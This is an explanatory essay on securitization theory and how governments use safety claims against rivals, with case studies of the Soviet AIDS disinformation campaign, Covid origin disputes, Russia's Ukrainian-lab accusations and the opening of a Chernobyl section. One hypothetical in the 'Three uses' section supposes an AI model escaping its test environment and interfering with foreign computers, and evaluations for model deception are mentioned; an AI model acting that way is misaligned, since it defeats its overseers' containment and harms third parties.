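# How rival governments use AI safety claims against each other

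## Securitization theory and three uses of a safety claim

A safety claim is a public statement that a technology, or the way a developer handles it, is or is not dangerous. AI companies make such claims about their own models and sometimes about a competitor's. Governments make them too, and the United States and China now use them against each other as accusations, reasons for bans and terms of negotiation. A claim used in one of these ways may still be true. Securitization theory, a branch of international relations scholarship, deals with how a technical matter becomes a question of survival, and it supplies most of the vocabulary for describing how rivals use safety claims.

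### What developers disclose, and why governments take an interest

Developers of the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, test them a good deal before and after release. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves, such as whether it can break into a computer network, would give a novice useful help with a pathogen, or tries to deceive its testers. Developers publish many of the results, usually in a long document released with the model. They also build safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests or limit who may use it. If a model looks too risky for the general public, its developer may offer it only to a small number of vetted customers. Some developers also publish accounts of accidents.

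Developers have less control over some models. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters the developer has published, and try to remove its safeguards. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, lets a competitor acquire some of a model's abilities without seeing its parameters.

Governments take an interest partly because developers know what their models can do and governments mostly do not. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of models above a certain threshold to report on their training and their test results. The US government also has its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Department of Commerce. But test results are also a kind of intelligence. If a report shows that a model can find flaws in banking software,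 a regulator learns what to guard against, and a foreign government learns what its opponent may soon be able to do.

None of this has to involve national survival. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, 2025) points out that drug and aviation regulators routinely impose reporting duties like those in the 2023 order.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

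Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. Researchers at a peace research institute in Copenhagen, known as the Copenhagen School, developed the idea around the end of the Cold War, when their field was debating whether "security" should cover poverty, migration and the environment as well as armies. Baele and Thomson's textbook chapter *Securitization Theory* traces the idea from a 1989 working paper by Ole Wæver to *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, which gave it its standard form.

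The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that some sentences do something instead of describing something. A person who says "I do" at a wedding is getting married, and it would be odd to ask whether the sentence is accurate. Wæver's 1995 chapter *Securitization and Desecuritization* applied this idea to the word "security". A state representative who calls an issue a security matter moves it into a special area and claims a right to use whatever means will block the danger.

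The 1998 book breaks the process into steps. It starts with a securitizing actor, who presents an issue as a threat to survival. This is usually a political leader, though Buzan and his co-authors also list bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups, and an AI company can fill the role as easily as a ministry can. The actor points to a referent object, which the actor claims is in danger. Classically that is the state, but Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an online explainer, gives examples from other fields, such as the whole economy or one industry, a nation's identity, the planet's climate, or even a single local species. An actor can present the same AI test result as a danger to a country's power grid, to its software industry or to the human race.

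Up to this point there is only what the theorists call a securitizing move. It succeeds if the audience, meaning whoever the actor has to persuade, accepts it. The standard for acceptance is fairly low. The claim must resonate enough to legitimize emergency measures, which are actions that the normal rules would not have allowed, such as unusual secrecy or a ban without the usual hearing. Vuori notes in *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024) that scholars still disagree over whether anyone must then take those measures. Success also depends on the speaker's standing and on whether the moment is favourable, and many moves fail.

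Desecuritization is the reverse process, which moves an issue from emergency handling back to ordinary politics or technical work. Wæver described three ways of doing it. Politicians can stop discussing the issue in terms of security, respond to it in ways that do not set off a spiral of mutual alarm, or return it to normal political bargaining. Copenhagen School scholars generally prefer desecuritization because they distrust the power that the word "security" gives people in office. "Power holders can always try to use the instrument of securitization" to gain control over an issue, Wæver wrote.

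An accused government has other options. Vuori distinguishes a reverse move, in which the accused returns the charge in the same terms, from a counter-move, in which it answers by drawing on its own identities and historical memories. He also takes up Wæver's comparison of securitization with raising a bet. A government that declares something a matter of survival stakes its credibility on that claim, and even if it wins the argument, it can be worse off because of what follows. Vuori's example is the American war on terror, which had wide international support at first. Washington later lost much of its reputation, even among allies, when its torture and surveillance practices became public.

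### Objections, and how far the replies go

The Belgian scholar Thierry Balzacq has pressed the best-known criticism since 2005. He argues that the original theory treats saying the word "security" as almost enough by itself, when its effect depends on the audience, the context and the speaker's power over the listeners. *'Securitization' revisited*, a 2016 review by Balzacq, Léonard and Ruzicka, collects the complaints about the audience. The 1998 book makes acceptance the decisive step but barely explains who has to accept, or how an observer could tell that they had. Wæver has agreed that the concept of audience needs a better definition.

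Several scholars have tried to supply one. Paul Roe studied the British decision to invade Iraq in 2003 and separated moral support from a formal mandate. Tony Blair never won over the public, but winning the vote in Parliament was enough. Wertman and Kaunert (2022) draw a similar line between a legal audience, whose consent the state's rules require, and a political audience, which counts because the actor or the audience itself believes it does. These distinctions work well for domestic politics but less well for a claim that one government makes about another country's laboratory, which may be aimed at a legislature, at allies who buy the same equipment, and at the accused government all at once.

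Vuori cites Indonesia as a case where context mattered. During the Cold War, the Western alarm about socialism took hold there because it fitted local ideas about bad elements working against the social order. The later American alarm about terrorism was expressed in equally local language but did not take hold in the same way, so the wording of a claim cannot by itself explain how people receive it. Vuori adds that most research on securitization has looked at democracies. In a one-party state, the audience for a security claim may be the bureaucracy or the party itself, and the purpose may be to justify something already done.

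A second group, which some label the Paris School, thinks the speeches are often irrelevant. Didier Bigo, Jef Huysmans and others study police officers, border guards and intelligence analysts, whose databases and routines can turn migration into a security problem without any minister declaring an emergency. Tugba Basaran found that the waiting zones inside airports, which look like an exceptional measure, often rest on ordinary laws. Balzacq and his co-authors conclude that emergency measures do not always mark a security issue, and they treat the study of routines as an addition to the study of speeches. That seems right, and it matters for AI, where the measure may well be a procurement rule or a line in a licensing form, which a study of dramatic speeches alone would miss.

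The most serious objection, for a subject like AI safety, is that the theory deliberately sets aside whether the threat is real. Securitization scholars study how a threat gains acceptance, and Vuori holds that its truth may interest the wider investigation but is not the main concern. These scholars argue that dangers "do not come with labels", so even a real one needs somebody to announce it and somebody to agree. That is true, and Iraq shows the value of the approach, since a majority of Americans accepted that Saddam Hussein had usable weapons of mass destruction when he had none. But because the theory treats false alarms and correct warnings alike, citizens cannot use it to distinguish them. Other people can often repeat and check an AI evaluation, at least in part, and there is no good reason to ignore what they find. It makes sense to use the theory to study how claims spread and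 to investigate their truth separately.

### Speaking for humanity

The theory as described so far deals mostly with states that cast each other as threats. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritization and security constellations*, extended it to what they call macrosecuritization, which means presenting something as a threat to humanity or another very large group, above the level of any single state. They had concentrated on states until then because states easily cast one another as dangerous, while audiences for a danger to the whole world are hard to find.

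Their four candidates were the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, climate change and the war on terror. A large claim of this kind groups smaller ones under it. Vuori gives the example of Beijing, which had long treated unrest in Xinjiang as counter-revolution and separatism but began to call it terrorism in September 2001, linking a domestic campaign to an international one. He also notes that most legal systems provide for national emergencies, so declaring one gives officials new powers, whereas declaring a global emergency usually does not. He adds that people who speak for the whole world tend to hide who is making the claim, so that no particular national interest shows. Someone who warns that AI endangers humanity may be right, and their country or company may also stand to gain.

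The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears wrote his dissertation on why claims of this kind so often fail. The memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract. No world authority can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf and act on it, so the outcome depends on the great powers. Their leaders hear two competing accounts of the danger, one in which humanity needs protection and one in which the nation does. According to Sears, which account wins depends on how stable the distribution of power is, the influence and interests of those at home who make security claims, and what political leaders themselves believe about the threat. When these conditions favour the national account, leaders fear the rival more than the common danger. He examined three cases: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control (1942–1946), the Biological Weapons Convention (1968–1972)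 and AI since 2014.

Sears's argument fits much of what people now say about AI, including the claim that the race with China rules out regulation. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), a journal article that builds on his work, offers another explanation that puts more weight on timing. In the 1940s people disagreed about whether the atomic bomb endangered humanity. Harry Truman was half persuaded, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea, according to the author's online summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*. By the time the danger was plain, institutions had grown up around the bomb, and the weapons had become hard to get rid of. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, also focus on time, but in another sense. To say that humanity faces an existential threat is to say that its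 time may run out, a link they argue earlier studies of nuclear weapons and climate change missed.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about national self-interest. They argue that a state which protects only itself may end up protecting others. If Washington makes AI companies guard their model parameters so that China cannot copy them, terrorists will also find them harder to steal. The historical example they give, which Sears also uses, is that states gave up biological weapons on national grounds and negotiated the convention afterwards. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly expanded its programme, so the example supports only the more modest point that a selfish motive does not make a safety measure useless.

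### Two studies of how governments talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells tested some of this on American material. They collected twenty-five "speech acts", meaning documents and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press (CNN and *The New York Times*). They coded the text under thirty headings, such as "risk", "adversary" and "regulation", and counted how often each heading appeared and which ones appeared together.

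The government texts use two kinds of language. Threat-based language names an enemy, treats the matter as urgent and leads to exceptional measures. Risk-based language deals with diffuse future harms and leads to precautions and regulation. The contrast is sharpest between two official documents. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body set up to advise the president and Congress, "militarization" made up 10.67% of all codings and "regulation" 3.34%, and the report referred to China 696 times. In Biden's 2023 executive order, the figures were 1.60% and 20.32%. Most of the scientific organisations spoke for humanity rather than one country. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, is classed as a threat-based claim about humanity. Leopold Aschenbrenner's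 essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) instead presented the United States as under threat from China. Two of the twenty-five texts did not treat AI as a security issue at all.

The paper favors the language of risk, arguing that it leads to steadier and more cooperative policy. Its evidence shows that both vocabularies exist, but cannot show what causes the choice between them, because the agencies that talk of threats wrote mostly under Trump's first administration and the texts that talk of risk come mostly from Biden's. The paper describes its findings on this question as inconclusive. Counting words in official documents also cannot show whether any audience accepted them, which is what matters by the theory's own definition.

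That study includes China only as the adversary. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts published between 2023 and 2025 by the European Union, the United States and China. They turned each set of texts into a network in which words are points and a line joins two words that occur within fifteen words of each other more often than expected by chance. They measured the association between two words with normalised pointwise mutual information, log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] divided by −log p(x,y), where p(x,y) is the share of fifteen-word windows that contain both words. Zero means no association and one means the words always occur together. They also scored each word by how many others it connects to and by how well connected its neighbours are, and read the second score as a sign of where enforcement happens.

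| | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-connected term | high risk (0.367) | risk (0.388) | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) |
| Terms at the core of enforcement | conformity assessment (0.455), notified body (0.451) | education (0.437), employment (0.401) | generated content (0.484), labelling (0.460) |
| Words closest to "safety" | health (0.517), security (0.319) | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342) | stability (0.242), testing (0.226) |

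Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary to mean different things. In the EU, safety is a property of a certified product. In the United States, it is the reliability of an engineered system, and in China it is closely tied to social order. They even say that no technical adjustment can reconcile the three meanings.

The evidence is not equally strong for all three descriptions. A window of fifteen words that slides along a text one word at a time passes over each word fifteen times. By the study's own counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each fall in exactly fifteen windows of the American texts, which means each appears once. The Chinese link between *anquan* and stability rests on about nine appearances. Only the European link with health, which rests on 65 or more, is well supported. Guo and Zhang also concede that policy texts may differ from what officials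 do. Their point that Chinese has a single word, *anquan*, where English has "safety" and "security" does not depend on these counts. A Chinese statement about AI *anquan* can refer to a malfunctioning model, a hostile power or unrest at home, so a translator has to choose between the two English words.

Beijing regularly accuses Washington of overstretching the concept of national security, above all in response to American controls on chip exports. This accusation closely resembles Wæver's worry about power holders, but the Chinese government is not a neutral critic. Vuori finds that its main effort abroad is to desecuritize its relations with the other great powers, and that talk of national and global security grew more prominent in China during the 2010s. Objecting to a rival's security claims is also a way of competing with that rival, though the objection can still be correct.

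### Three uses and four questions

Suppose an American developer publishes a report admitting that one of its models escaped a test environment and interfered with computers abroad. A foreign government can treat the report as a grievance, which is a rival's safety practice or accident presented as a wrong done to one's own side, perhaps only to embarrass the rival and win sympathy. It can also use the report as a justification, which is a safety claim given as the reason for a ban, sanction or other restriction, and keep the company's products out of its market. Or it can make the report a bargaining condition, which is a safety demand the other side must meet before talks or concessions, and refuse to discuss anything else until inspectors have seen the laboratory.

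Of the three uses, a justification comes closest to the full Copenhagen sequence, with an actor, an audience and a measure. A grievance may go no further than an accusation. A bargaining condition can return a quarrel to ordinary diplomacy, or it can be a demand that the government making it knows the other side will never accept. A government may move from one use to another within weeks, and the developer's own government can cite the same report as grounds for controlling the company.

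In each version the developer would have been better off, at least in the short term, if it had kept quiet. The disclosure penalty is the extra harm to a developer because a rival or its own government may use what it discloses. Evidence is needed to establish how large the penalty is and whether it changes what companies publish. Companies also gain from some safety claims, for instance when a warning about a foreign competitor leads to a ban on its products, so a developer's account of an episode needs the same checking as a minister's.

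For any particular episode there are four things to find out.

1. How far is the claim true? The answer may be "partly", or "true of the accident and false about its cause", and it should come from evidence other than the word of whoever is making the accusation.
2. Who recast the claim, and for whom? A company's technical finding may pass through a newspaper, a legislator and a foreign ministry, and each has its own audience to persuade.
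3. What measure did it license? This includes quiet administrative rules as well as announced bans, and sometimes the answer is that nothing followed.
4. What did the party that had disclosed do next? It may have published less, carried on as before, shared its results only with its own government, or opened itself up to more outside testing.

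## Biosafety accusations: Fort Detrick, Wuhan and the laboratories in Ukraine

Governments accused each other's biological laboratories long before they accused each other's AI companies, and historians now have some of the secret files from the oldest dispute. A gap in the law makes such accusations easy. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans states from developing or stockpiling germs as weapons but lets them keep small amounts for protective and peaceful work. A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine has to grow anthrax, and the convention has no inspectors to confirm what the anthrax is for. The US Army developed biological weapons at Fort Detrick in Maryland, the best-known American site, until President Nixon ended the programme in 1969. The Army's infectious-disease institute now does defensive research there.

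### AIDS and Fort Detrick

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet daily in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter that it attributed to a well-known American scientist. The writer claimed that Fort Detrick and the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) had developed AIDS as a weapon, and that Pakistan would be the next testing ground. The letter's publication is hard to document. As Geissler and Sprinkle recount in *Disinformation squared* (2013), *Patriot*'s editor never produced a copy when an Indian reporter asked for one, and a British newspaper concluded in 1986 that *Patriot* had never run the story. Their own copy, obtained from the State Department, has "July 16, 83" written on it by hand, while others give 17 July. The letter drew little reaction, according to East Carolina University's *Operation Denver* (2023), and the story did not resurface for two years.

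The KGB then revived the story. On 7 September 1985 it sent a telegram to Bulgarian state security, which the historians Christopher Nehring and Douglas Selvage published in the Wilson Center's *Operation "Denver"*. The KGB said it wanted people abroad to believe that AIDS came from secret Pentagon weapons experiments that had "spun out of control", and cited Indian press reports as evidence. On 30 October the Moscow weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* told the story to Soviet readers and cited *Patriot*, without mentioning that the source was a two-year-old anonymous letter.

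Jakob Segal, a retired biophysicist in East Berlin, soon gave the claim some respectability. He argued that the Army had made the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick in 1977 by splicing together a sheep virus called visna and a human leukaemia virus, HTLV-1. His paper circulated as a brochure at the Non-Aligned Movement's summit in Harare in the late summer of 1986. Many African journalists and politicians welcomed it because Western scientists were saying that the disease had come from Africa, which sounded to them like blame.

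The State Department's *Soviet Influence Activities* (1987) traces one version of the story from paper to paper. The London *Sunday Express* interviewed Segal on 26 October 1986, and two other British newspapers rebutted him within two weeks. A Spanish magazine nevertheless printed excerpts in November. An Argentine daily copied the Spanish magazine on 1 February 1987, and about a week later the Soviet news agency TASS reported the claim as an Argentine story. A Nigerian paper then ran the TASS item with a Buenos Aires dateline, at about the time the Argentine paper retracted its story. By July 1987 the story had appeared in 80 countries and more than 30 languages, according to War Room, an online journal of the US Army War College. These figures don't measure how many readers believed it.

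The accusation was false. Geissler and Sprinkle summarise the genetic evidence that the main group of AIDS viruses passed from chimpanzees to people in Cameroon in 1908, give or take a couple of decades. Nobody had cloned Segal's two parent viruses before 1983, so nobody could have spliced them in 1977. American officials were right to reject the accusation, although they got one detail wrong in their rebuttal by reporting a belief among experts that the virus was thousands of years old. The leading Soviet specialist, Viktor Zhdanov, agreed that the accusation was false. Zhdanov, who directed the main virology institute in Moscow, told reporters in June 1986 that the question of American authorship was ridiculous.

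The campaign lasted because some of the facts around it were true. Fort Detrick had been a weapons centre and did do some AIDS research, as the Pentagon itself said in 1987, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Sovs: U.S. Created AIDS*. The KGB also chose its audience well, aiming mainly at newspapers in Africa, Asia and Latin America, many of which could not afford Western news services, and at people living near American bases.

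Retaliation was also part of the motive. The State Department had accused the Soviet Union in 1982 of using toxin weapons in South-East Asia, and in February 1985 of keeping an offensive germ-weapons programme in breach of the convention. The 1985 charge was correct, but the 1982 charge has held up badly because the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues found that the "yellow rain" offered as evidence was largely bee droppings.

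Washington applied its most direct pressure through its health officials. At a joint US-Soviet health committee in Washington on 14–16 April 1987, the American side, led by the assistant health secretary Robert Windom and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop, told the Soviet delegates that direct collaboration on AIDS would be impossible while the campaign continued. This condition was unusually easy to meet, since Moscow had only to withdraw a false claim. According to the CIA's *AIDS in the USSR*, a paper from the end of 1988, Soviet medical experts had persuaded their leaders in February 1987 to accept that the country had its own AIDS problem, so the refusal withheld something that the Soviet health authorities had begun to want.

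It did not work at once. In an August cable, the State Department reported that the charges were still appearing although the Politburo had approved more research with Western experts. On 23 October, Secretary of State George Shultz complained to Mikhail Gorbachev in person that Moscow was peddling "bum dope" about AIDS. On 30 October, the government newspaper *Izvestia* carried an article in which two prominent scientists, Roald Sagdeyev and Vitaly Goldansky, distanced the Soviet Academy of Sciences from the claim and said they had protested against it. The State Department's spokesman welcomed the article and said the allegations had held back proposals for joint work on the disease (Gedda, 1987, *US Welcomes Soviet Disavowal on AIDS Reports*).

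Accounts differ over what ended the campaign. INSS's *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, a study from the US National Defense University, mainly credits the interagency group that exposed Soviet forgeries and Gorbachev's embarrassment at the publicity. It dates the disavowal to November, though the Associated Press dispatch shows it came slightly earlier. Hi-story Lessons, a European history-teaching site, credits diplomacy, including a threat by a senior official of the US Information Agency in the summer of 1987 to suspend AIDS research and perhaps other cooperation. The order of events fits a combination of the two. The refusal gave Soviet scientists who already disbelieved the story a practical argument to use with their own leaders, while the publicity and Shultz's complaint made it a problem for Gorbachev himself. The record contains no evidence that either would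 have been enough alone.

Contact did improve. In May 1988 Soviet scientists and officials visited Washington for talks on biological weapons, and a confidential summary by the National Academy of Sciences (1988) records that they disowned the AIDS story at once. They toured part of the Fort Detrick institute, including a high-containment laboratory, and promised to try to arrange a return visit. The two sides discussed placing young researchers in each other's institutes. When McSweegan's *Soviets Seek West's Help on AIDS* appeared, the two countries' academies were about to discuss joint vaccine research.

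At the same meeting, the Americans raised a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk, about which Soviet officials had refused to give details, and thanked their guests for now providing more information. But the account that Soviet physicians were giving American audiences that spring, which blamed contaminated meat, was untrue. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Moscow was therefore still concealing a fatal accident at one of its own laboratories after it had withdrawn its false accusation about an American one.

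The story persisted. In The MIT Press Reader's *Lessons From Operation “Denver,” the KGB’s Massive AIDS Disinformation Campaign* (2020), Selvage told the historian Mark Kramer that the East German secret police claimed to have helped pay for a film about it, which West German television showed in 1989. The film-makers deny this, and Geissler and Sprinkle give good reasons to distrust the service's boasts. In 1992, Russia's foreign intelligence agency acknowledged the KGB's role. The Fort Detrick theory was still one of those that influenced President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa, whose government delayed effective AIDS treatment. Selvage cites an estimate that the delay contributed to as many as 300,000 deaths.

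### Wuhan, and Fort Detrick again

The first known cluster of Covid-19 appeared in December 2019 in the Chinese city of Wuhan, which has an institute of virology that collects and studies bat coronaviruses. On 30 April 2020 President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence that the virus came from the institute. Three days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo spoke of "enormous evidence", but neither man published any. On the day Trump spoke, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said only that the virus was not man-made or genetically modified, and that intelligence agencies were still examining whether the outbreak began with infected animals or a laboratory accident.

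The American case did include one real safety problem. In January 2018 US diplomats reported on visits to the institute's new maximum-containment laboratory, where scientists had told them that it was seriously short of the trained staff needed to run it safely. The diplomats passed this on partly to argue for more American help. In April 2020 *The Washington Post* published parts of the cable, and supporters of the leak theory have cited it ever since. The cable shows that the laboratory was short of staff, but not that the virus was there. The institute says that it did its coronavirus work in laboratories with lower containment, which critics regard as a safety problem in itself. The Wuhan scientists had admitted a weakness to foreign visitors who might help them fix it, and two years later American politicians were quoting the admission against them.

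Chinese officials had already made their own accusation. On 12 March 2020 the foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian suggested on Twitter that the US Army might have brought the epidemic to Wuhan, where American soldiers had competed in the Military World Games the previous October. Over the next year Chinese diplomats and state newspapers focused their accusations on Fort Detrick. In Vuori's terms this was a reverse move. Selvage recognised the old Soviet theme and said he was surprised that Beijing had revived it for a new virus.

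They too could point to a real lapse. In July 2019 the CDC ordered the Army's institute at Fort Detrick to stop its work on the most dangerous pathogens. A flood in 2018 had damaged the steam plant that sterilised the institute's waste water, and inspectors found that the chemical system replacing it did not meet the standard. They also found that staff had not followed some containment procedures and that some had missed required training. The Army said that nothing dangerous had escaped. The CDC declined to give the press a full explanation, citing national security. It allowed some work to resume that November and restored full operations in the spring of 2020.

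Chinese officials and state media set these facts beside an outbreak of respiratory illness at a Virginia retirement community in the summer of 2019 and a wave of lung injuries among American vapers, and invited people to conclude that the virus had leaked from the institute. But the closure order is evidence about waste water and training. Nobody has produced evidence that the institute held the Covid virus or a close ancestor of it in 2019, or of a chain of infection from Maryland to Wuhan. The inference has the same flaw as the one from the Wuhan cable. Poor procedures mean that a germ could escape from a laboratory, but showing that a particular germ escaped on a particular date requires separate evidence. The CDC's silence about its reasons did not help, because it left other people to supply them.

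Most of the international argument took place at the World Health Organization (WHO). A joint team of foreign and Chinese experts spent four weeks in Wuhan early in 2021 and reported in March that a laboratory origin was "extremely unlikely". The WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that the team had not examined the possibility thoroughly enough and had struggled to get raw data. On 16 July he proposed a second phase, with audits of laboratories in the area where the first cases appeared. On 22 July Zeng Yixin, a deputy head of China's National Health Commission, rejected the plan, saying it showed disrespect for common sense and arrogance toward science. A month later China's ambassador in Geneva wrote to the WHO that if it investigated laboratories it should investigate Fort Detrick and a coronavirus laboratory at the University of North Carolina, which turned the accusation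 into a bargaining condition that Beijing could expect Washington to refuse.

China restricted publication on the virus before Trump and Pompeo made their accusations, so the accusations did not cause its secrecy. On 3 January 2020 the Chinese health authorities ordered laboratories not to publish anything about the new disease without permission. On 11 January the virologist Zhang Yongzhen released the first genome of the virus anyway, and the next day officials closed his Shanghai laboratory for "rectification". By early March, as the Associated Press later found from leaked documents, researchers needed central government approval before publishing on the origin of the virus. The accusations may have made the restrictions harder to lift, since any official who released awkward data would also have been giving it to Washington.

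Some data came out only later. In June 2020 Chinese researchers had the US National Institutes of Health remove early SARS-CoV-2 sequences from Wuhan from a public archive, and in 2021 the American biologist Jesse Bloom recovered thirteen partial sequences from cloud storage. Early in 2023 scientists from China's disease-control agency uploaded genetic data from swabs of the Wuhan market where many early patients had worked or shopped. The files disappeared from view after foreign researchers noticed them. The WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens asked in its *SAGO statement on newly released SARS-CoV-2 metagenomics data from China CDC* for all remaining sequences to be made public, and encouraged foreign researchers to work with the Chinese scientists.

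The group's final report, the WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2*, dated 27 June 2025, concluded that the weight of the available evidence suggests that the virus spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. The group could not say when, where or how this happened. The WHO said it had requested but not received from China hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and biosafety conditions at the city's laboratories. Global News reported that the lack of laboratory information made the laboratory hypothesis hard for the group to examine.

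According to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*, Tedros said that the WHO had also asked governments other than China for their intelligence reports on the origin, but that neither it nor the group had seen the reports or the data behind them. He therefore ruled out no hypothesis. Critics quoted by IPS (2025) thought that the group's report added almost nothing. One member had resigned shortly before publication, and three others had removed their names from it. In Nature's *COVID’s origins*, the remaining 23 restated the conclusion that there can be no certainty until more data become available.

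American intelligence agencies have never agreed on the origin of Covid-19. In a summary released in August 2021, four of them and the National Intelligence Council leaned towards natural infection with low confidence, one leaned towards a laboratory incident with moderate confidence, and three did not choose between the two. In January 2025 the CIA came to favour a laboratory origin, also with low confidence. That April the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as established, and within two weeks the Chinese government issued a white paper suggesting that the virus might have emerged earlier in the United States. Both governments were more certain in public than the evidence allowed. An accident in Wuhan remains possible, and the weakness of the political claims for it is not evidence against it.

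American officials acted on their claim. In April 2020 the National Institutes of Health cancelled a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that had funded some of the Wuhan institute's bat research. In 2023 the health department barred the institute from federal funding for ten years because it had not handed over laboratory records. An executive order of May 2025 ended federal funding for risky pathogen experiments in China and other "countries of concern". President Trump also cited the WHO's handling of the pandemic when he ordered the United States out of the organisation in January 2025. There is a reasonable safety argument for refusing to fund a laboratory that will not show its records. Leaving the WHO is harder to defend on safety grounds, because the United States lost its seat in the one body that was still asking China for the data.

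As early as 2020, Selvage thought that unsupported American claims about the laboratory were also making people in other countries less willing to listen to well-supported criticism, such as criticism of Wuhan officials for silencing doctors who tried to warn their colleagues. Beijing could dismiss both as "China-bashing".

### The laboratories in Ukraine

Russia had made a similar accusation against Georgia before it accused the laboratories in Ukraine. In 2018 Russian state-backed media claimed that the Lugar Center near Tbilisi, a public health laboratory that the US Defense Department had helped to fund, was testing biological weapons and had infected Georgians. The Georgian government invited foreign experts to inspect the centre that November. Russia declined to take part, and the experts who did reported nothing inconsistent with peaceful work.

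The Ukrainian laboratories belonged to the same American programme, which began as an effort to secure germs and expertise left over from the Soviet weapons complex. By 2022 the Pentagon had spent about 200 million dollars on 46 Ukrainian laboratories, clinics and diagnostic sites under an agreement signed in 2005. On 6 March 2022, ten days after the invasion began, the Russian defence ministry said it had found evidence of a military biological programme in Ukraine and that staff were hurriedly destroying pathogens to hide it. Ten days later Vladimir Putin cited the laboratories in his public case for the war. China's foreign ministry took up the accusation within days and demanded that the United States account for what it said were 336 laboratories in 30 countries.

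Several parts of the story were accurate. The Pentagon paid for the laboratories, some of them kept dangerous pathogens, as public health laboratories do, and staff destroyed samples. The WHO had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens so that shelling could not release them. Robert Pope, who ran the American programme, had warned in February that damage to the laboratories could be dangerous and that some collections might include old Soviet strains. On 8 March a senator asked Under Secretary of State Victoria Nuland whether Ukraine had biological weapons. She replied that it had "biological research facilities" and that she was worried Russian troops might seize them. Her reply was truthful but did not answer the question, and Russian officials presented it as a confession. She would have done better to say "no" and then explain.

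Moscow then took the accusation through the convention's procedures. Article V obliges member states to consult one another about problems, and later conferences of the members added the right to call a formal consultative meeting. The only earlier one was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of dropping a crop-eating insect from an aircraft and the members could not reach a definite conclusion. Russia requested the second, held in Geneva in late August and early September 2022. Russian delegates presented captured documents, questions about the American contracts, and a US patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. The American and Ukrainian delegations answered in writing and in person. The meeting works by consensus, so it ended without an agreed finding because Russia declared itself unsatisfied.

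Article VI allows a member to lodge a complaint with the UN Security Council. In October Russia became the first state to do so, submitting a draft resolution that would have sent a commission of the Council's fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November 2022 Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes, so the draft would have failed even without a veto. Several abstaining states said that Russia had not offered enough evidence to justify an inquiry.

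No international team has inspected the Ukrainian laboratories for weapons work, which limits what outsiders can claim. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, repeatedly told the Council that the UN was not aware of any biological weapons programme in Ukraine, and that it had neither the mandate nor the capacity to investigate. Her statements are weak evidence on their own, but Russia's own material provides stronger evidence against the accusation. Biologists, some of them working in Russia, read the documents that the defence ministry had published and found that the destroyed strains were ordinary ones for a public health laboratory. Russian forces also held the city of Kherson, which had a laboratory on the American list, from March to November 2022. Moscow presented documents from the territory it occupied, but never a weapon or equipment for making one.

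The accused governments continued to disclose information, at least on paper. In June 2022 the Pentagon published a fact sheet listing the number of sites and the amount it had spent, and the American and Ukrainian governments both answered questions in Geneva. Ukrainian scientists lost part of the reference collections that laboratories need to identify outbreaks, because of the war rather than the accusation. In December 2022 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to set up a working group on subjects including compliance and verification. They had made little progress on verification since 2001, when the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have created an inspectorate.

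## Nuclear safety accusations: Chernobyl, Taishan and the Fukushima water

Nuclear accidents are harder to hide than laboratory leaks because fallout drifts across borders and any government with a detector can measure it. In the years after Chernobyl, states also adopted a treaty that obliges them to report nuclear accidents, and the industry formed an association whose members inspect one another's plants, neither of which exists in biology. The treaty and the association didn't help much in two later disputes, over a Chinese reactor at Taishan and over the water that Japan releases from Fukushima.

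### Chernobyl and the duty to report

Reactor 4 at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986. The authorities evacuated the neighbouring town of Pripyat the next afternoon but told foreign governments nothing. On the morning of 28 April a worker at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden, about 1,100 kilometres away, set off a radiation alarm. The Swedes worked out from the winds that the source was in the Soviet Union, and officials in Moscow at first denied knowing of any accident. At nine that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, a newsreader on Soviet television read out a statement of a few sentences. TASS followed it with a dispatch about nuclear mishaps in the United States, including the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

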